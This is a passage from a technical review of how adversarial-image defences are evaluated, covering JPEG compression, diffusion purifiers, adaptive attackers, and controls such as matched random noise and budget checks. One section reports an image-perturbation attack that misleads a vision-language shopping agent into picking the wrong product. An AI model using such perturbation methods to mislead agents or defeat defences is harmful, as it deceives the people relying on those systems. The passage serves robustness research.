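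They also used distances to test whether an attacker could undo the defence. To count as undoing it, an attack had to lower accuracy to the undefended level and move the picture closer to the original by both SSIM and LPIPS. The second condition separates undoing the defence from damaging the picture. An attacker with full access to the defence nearly succeeded. Accuracy under a later attack fell from 86.3% to 76.2%, compared with 74.0% for undefended pictures, and both SSIM and LPIPS improved. For an older defence, Bi-Level, accuracy also fell and LPIPS improved slightly, but SSIM got worse. They could not explain why the two measures disagreed.

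### Perturbations added after compression

An attacker may also alter a picture after a codec has processed it. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. The classifier receives g(x) + η rather than the usual g(x + δ), and the budget for η is measured from the compressed picture. The codec never acts on η, so it cannot remove any of it, and the attacker does not need gradients through the codec.

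Evans and colleagues compared compressing images before and after a single-step attack, using CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-18 classifier. When they compressed the images first, the attack reduced accuracy from 79.26% to 8.46%. When they attacked first, so that the perturbations passed through the codec, compression raised accuracy from 23.38% to 45.86%.

They go further and argue that compression makes a classifier easier to fool. Testing that requires attacks of equal size on original and compressed pictures:

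| Budget (0–1 scale) | Accuracy, attack on original | Accuracy, attack on compressed picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.10% | 38.20% |
| 0.04 | 22.80% | 19.50% |
| 0.06 | 10.03% | 8.46% |
| 0.08 | 4.50% | 3.80% |

The effect is in the claimed direction but small, and it shrinks as the attack budget grows, although the paper states that it grows. On six adversarially trained classifiers at 8/255, attacks on compressed images left accuracy 4.5 to 8.8 points lower. Some of this drop may come from JPEG compression itself, which lowers accuracy even without an attack. The budgets are also uncertain, because the paper gives the 10.03% result once for a budget of 0.06 and once for 0.03.

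They attribute this to compression shrinking the region around an image where the classifier gives the right label. On 100 images, the share of nearby points with the right label fell as JPEG compression became stronger. But they moved each image before compressing it, which is the reverse of the order in their attack. The argument behind CLEVER shows that a label must be safe up to a distance of m/K, but they present m/K as the largest distance at which a label can be safe. A smaller m/K therefore does not prove that the model is weaker.

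With the same attack budget, a compressed image can end up farther from the original than an uncompressed one, because it starts with a reconstruction error. On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, the PSNR relative to the originals was 38.04 dB for PGD images and 30.48 dB for images compressed before PGD, so the second group was about 2.4 times as far away in ℓ2 distance. Part of this difference may come from unequal attack budgets, because the paper's default settings allow PGD 2/255 on original images and about 5/255 on compressed ones.

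### Attackers who know the defence

Distances computed on one attacker's images may not apply to an attacker who knows more. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for an AI agent that reads web pages. The agent, built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, had to choose a named product from five on a shop page. The attacker could change each pixel value in the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which is enough for a person to see.

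The table gives the agent's accuracy on 60 attacked pages. Lin and colleagues call the first attacker "grey-box", but this attacker doesn't know about the defence, whereas Räber and colleagues' grey-box attacker does.

| Defence | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier with one noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% |
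| Divide-and-Conquer, a diffusion purifier with two noise levels | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer with more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG lost 79% of its accuracy to the informed attacker and random noise lost 69%, so most of their apparent robustness depended on the attacker not knowing about the defence. The purifiers kept more of their accuracy, but ordinary Divide-and-Conquer lost almost as many points as JPEG. Its accuracy of 57.5% was measured on only 60 pages and has a 95% interval from 45% to 70%. Lin and colleagues treat the purifiers' results as upper bounds.

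They also measured how much of some smooth, slowly varying perturbations remained on the attacked photo after purification. With Divide-and-Conquer, a median of 91% of the energy (squared length) remained, which is about 95% of the length. Liu and Wei's purifier reduced random noise on CIFAR-10 to 23% of its length. The purifiers, images and budgets differ, but smooth perturbations probably survive better because they look more like ordinary picture content. Divide-and-Conquer still kept 87.5% accuracy against a set of attacks that included these perturbations, so a defence can protect a model from uninformed attackers while leaving most of a perturbation's length in place.

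### Controls for a table of distances

The first control to add is random noise with the same ℓ2 length as the adversarial perturbation. For each adversarial image, the researcher adds this noise to the clean image, then runs the defence on both the noisy and adversarial images. This separates the defence's general effect on images from its response to the attack. If the defence shrinks the attack's perturbations just as much as the noise, those perturbations may not be special. The random-gradient test used on Hyperprior replaces the attacker's gradients instead of the perturbation.

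For a randomised defence, both runs need the same seeds, or the distance between the outputs will include the defence's own scatter.

Reporting distances separately for successful and failed attacks, with the number of images in each group, shows the selection effect. Images that the classifier gets wrong after the defence even without an attack need a third group, because counting them as successful attacks would attribute errors caused by the defence to the attack.

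Raising the budget is a way to check that the attack works. A larger budget still allows every smaller perturbation, so the attack's success rate should not fall as the budget grows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* adds that no classifier can beat random guessing at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, because the attacker can turn every picture plain grey. The designers of AI-Guardian, another defence, claimed that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time at a budget of 2.0, twice the pixel range. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) identified this as a sign of a faulty evaluation, and its own attack reduced AI-Guardian's accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.25.

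The limit of random guessing applies only if the attacker can change the whole picture. In Lin and colleagues' test, Divide-and-Conquer had 30% accuracy at 128/255, compared with 20% for guessing, but the attacker controlled only one photo and could not erase the right product. Accuracy rose from 70% to 75% between 16/255 and 24/255, but this change is too small to interpret with only ten pages.

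*Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) describes a related check that needs no gradients. The researcher samples random points far from the clean image and, whenever one fools the model, continues the search at shorter distances. If the search finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed, the attack has failed.

Stopping attacks too early accounted for much of the apparent benefit of realism in CRDR, and longer attacks guard against this. Lin and colleagues tripled the number of steps on 20 pages and added a restart. Accuracy fell from 95% to 80% for the purifier with one noise level, and from 97.5% to 95% for Divide-and-Conquer. These starting accuracies are far above those in their main test, so the check provides little evidence about whether the main attack had run long enough. More steps also cannot correct an attack that optimises the wrong objective.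 Tramèr and colleagues found defences that had been evaluated using a loss that an attack could fully optimise without changing the label.

An adaptive attack addresses that problem and also rules out robustness that depends on the attacker not knowing the defence. The researcher then has to measure the distances again on the adaptive attack's images, because the earlier distances were measured on perturbations from a weaker attacker.
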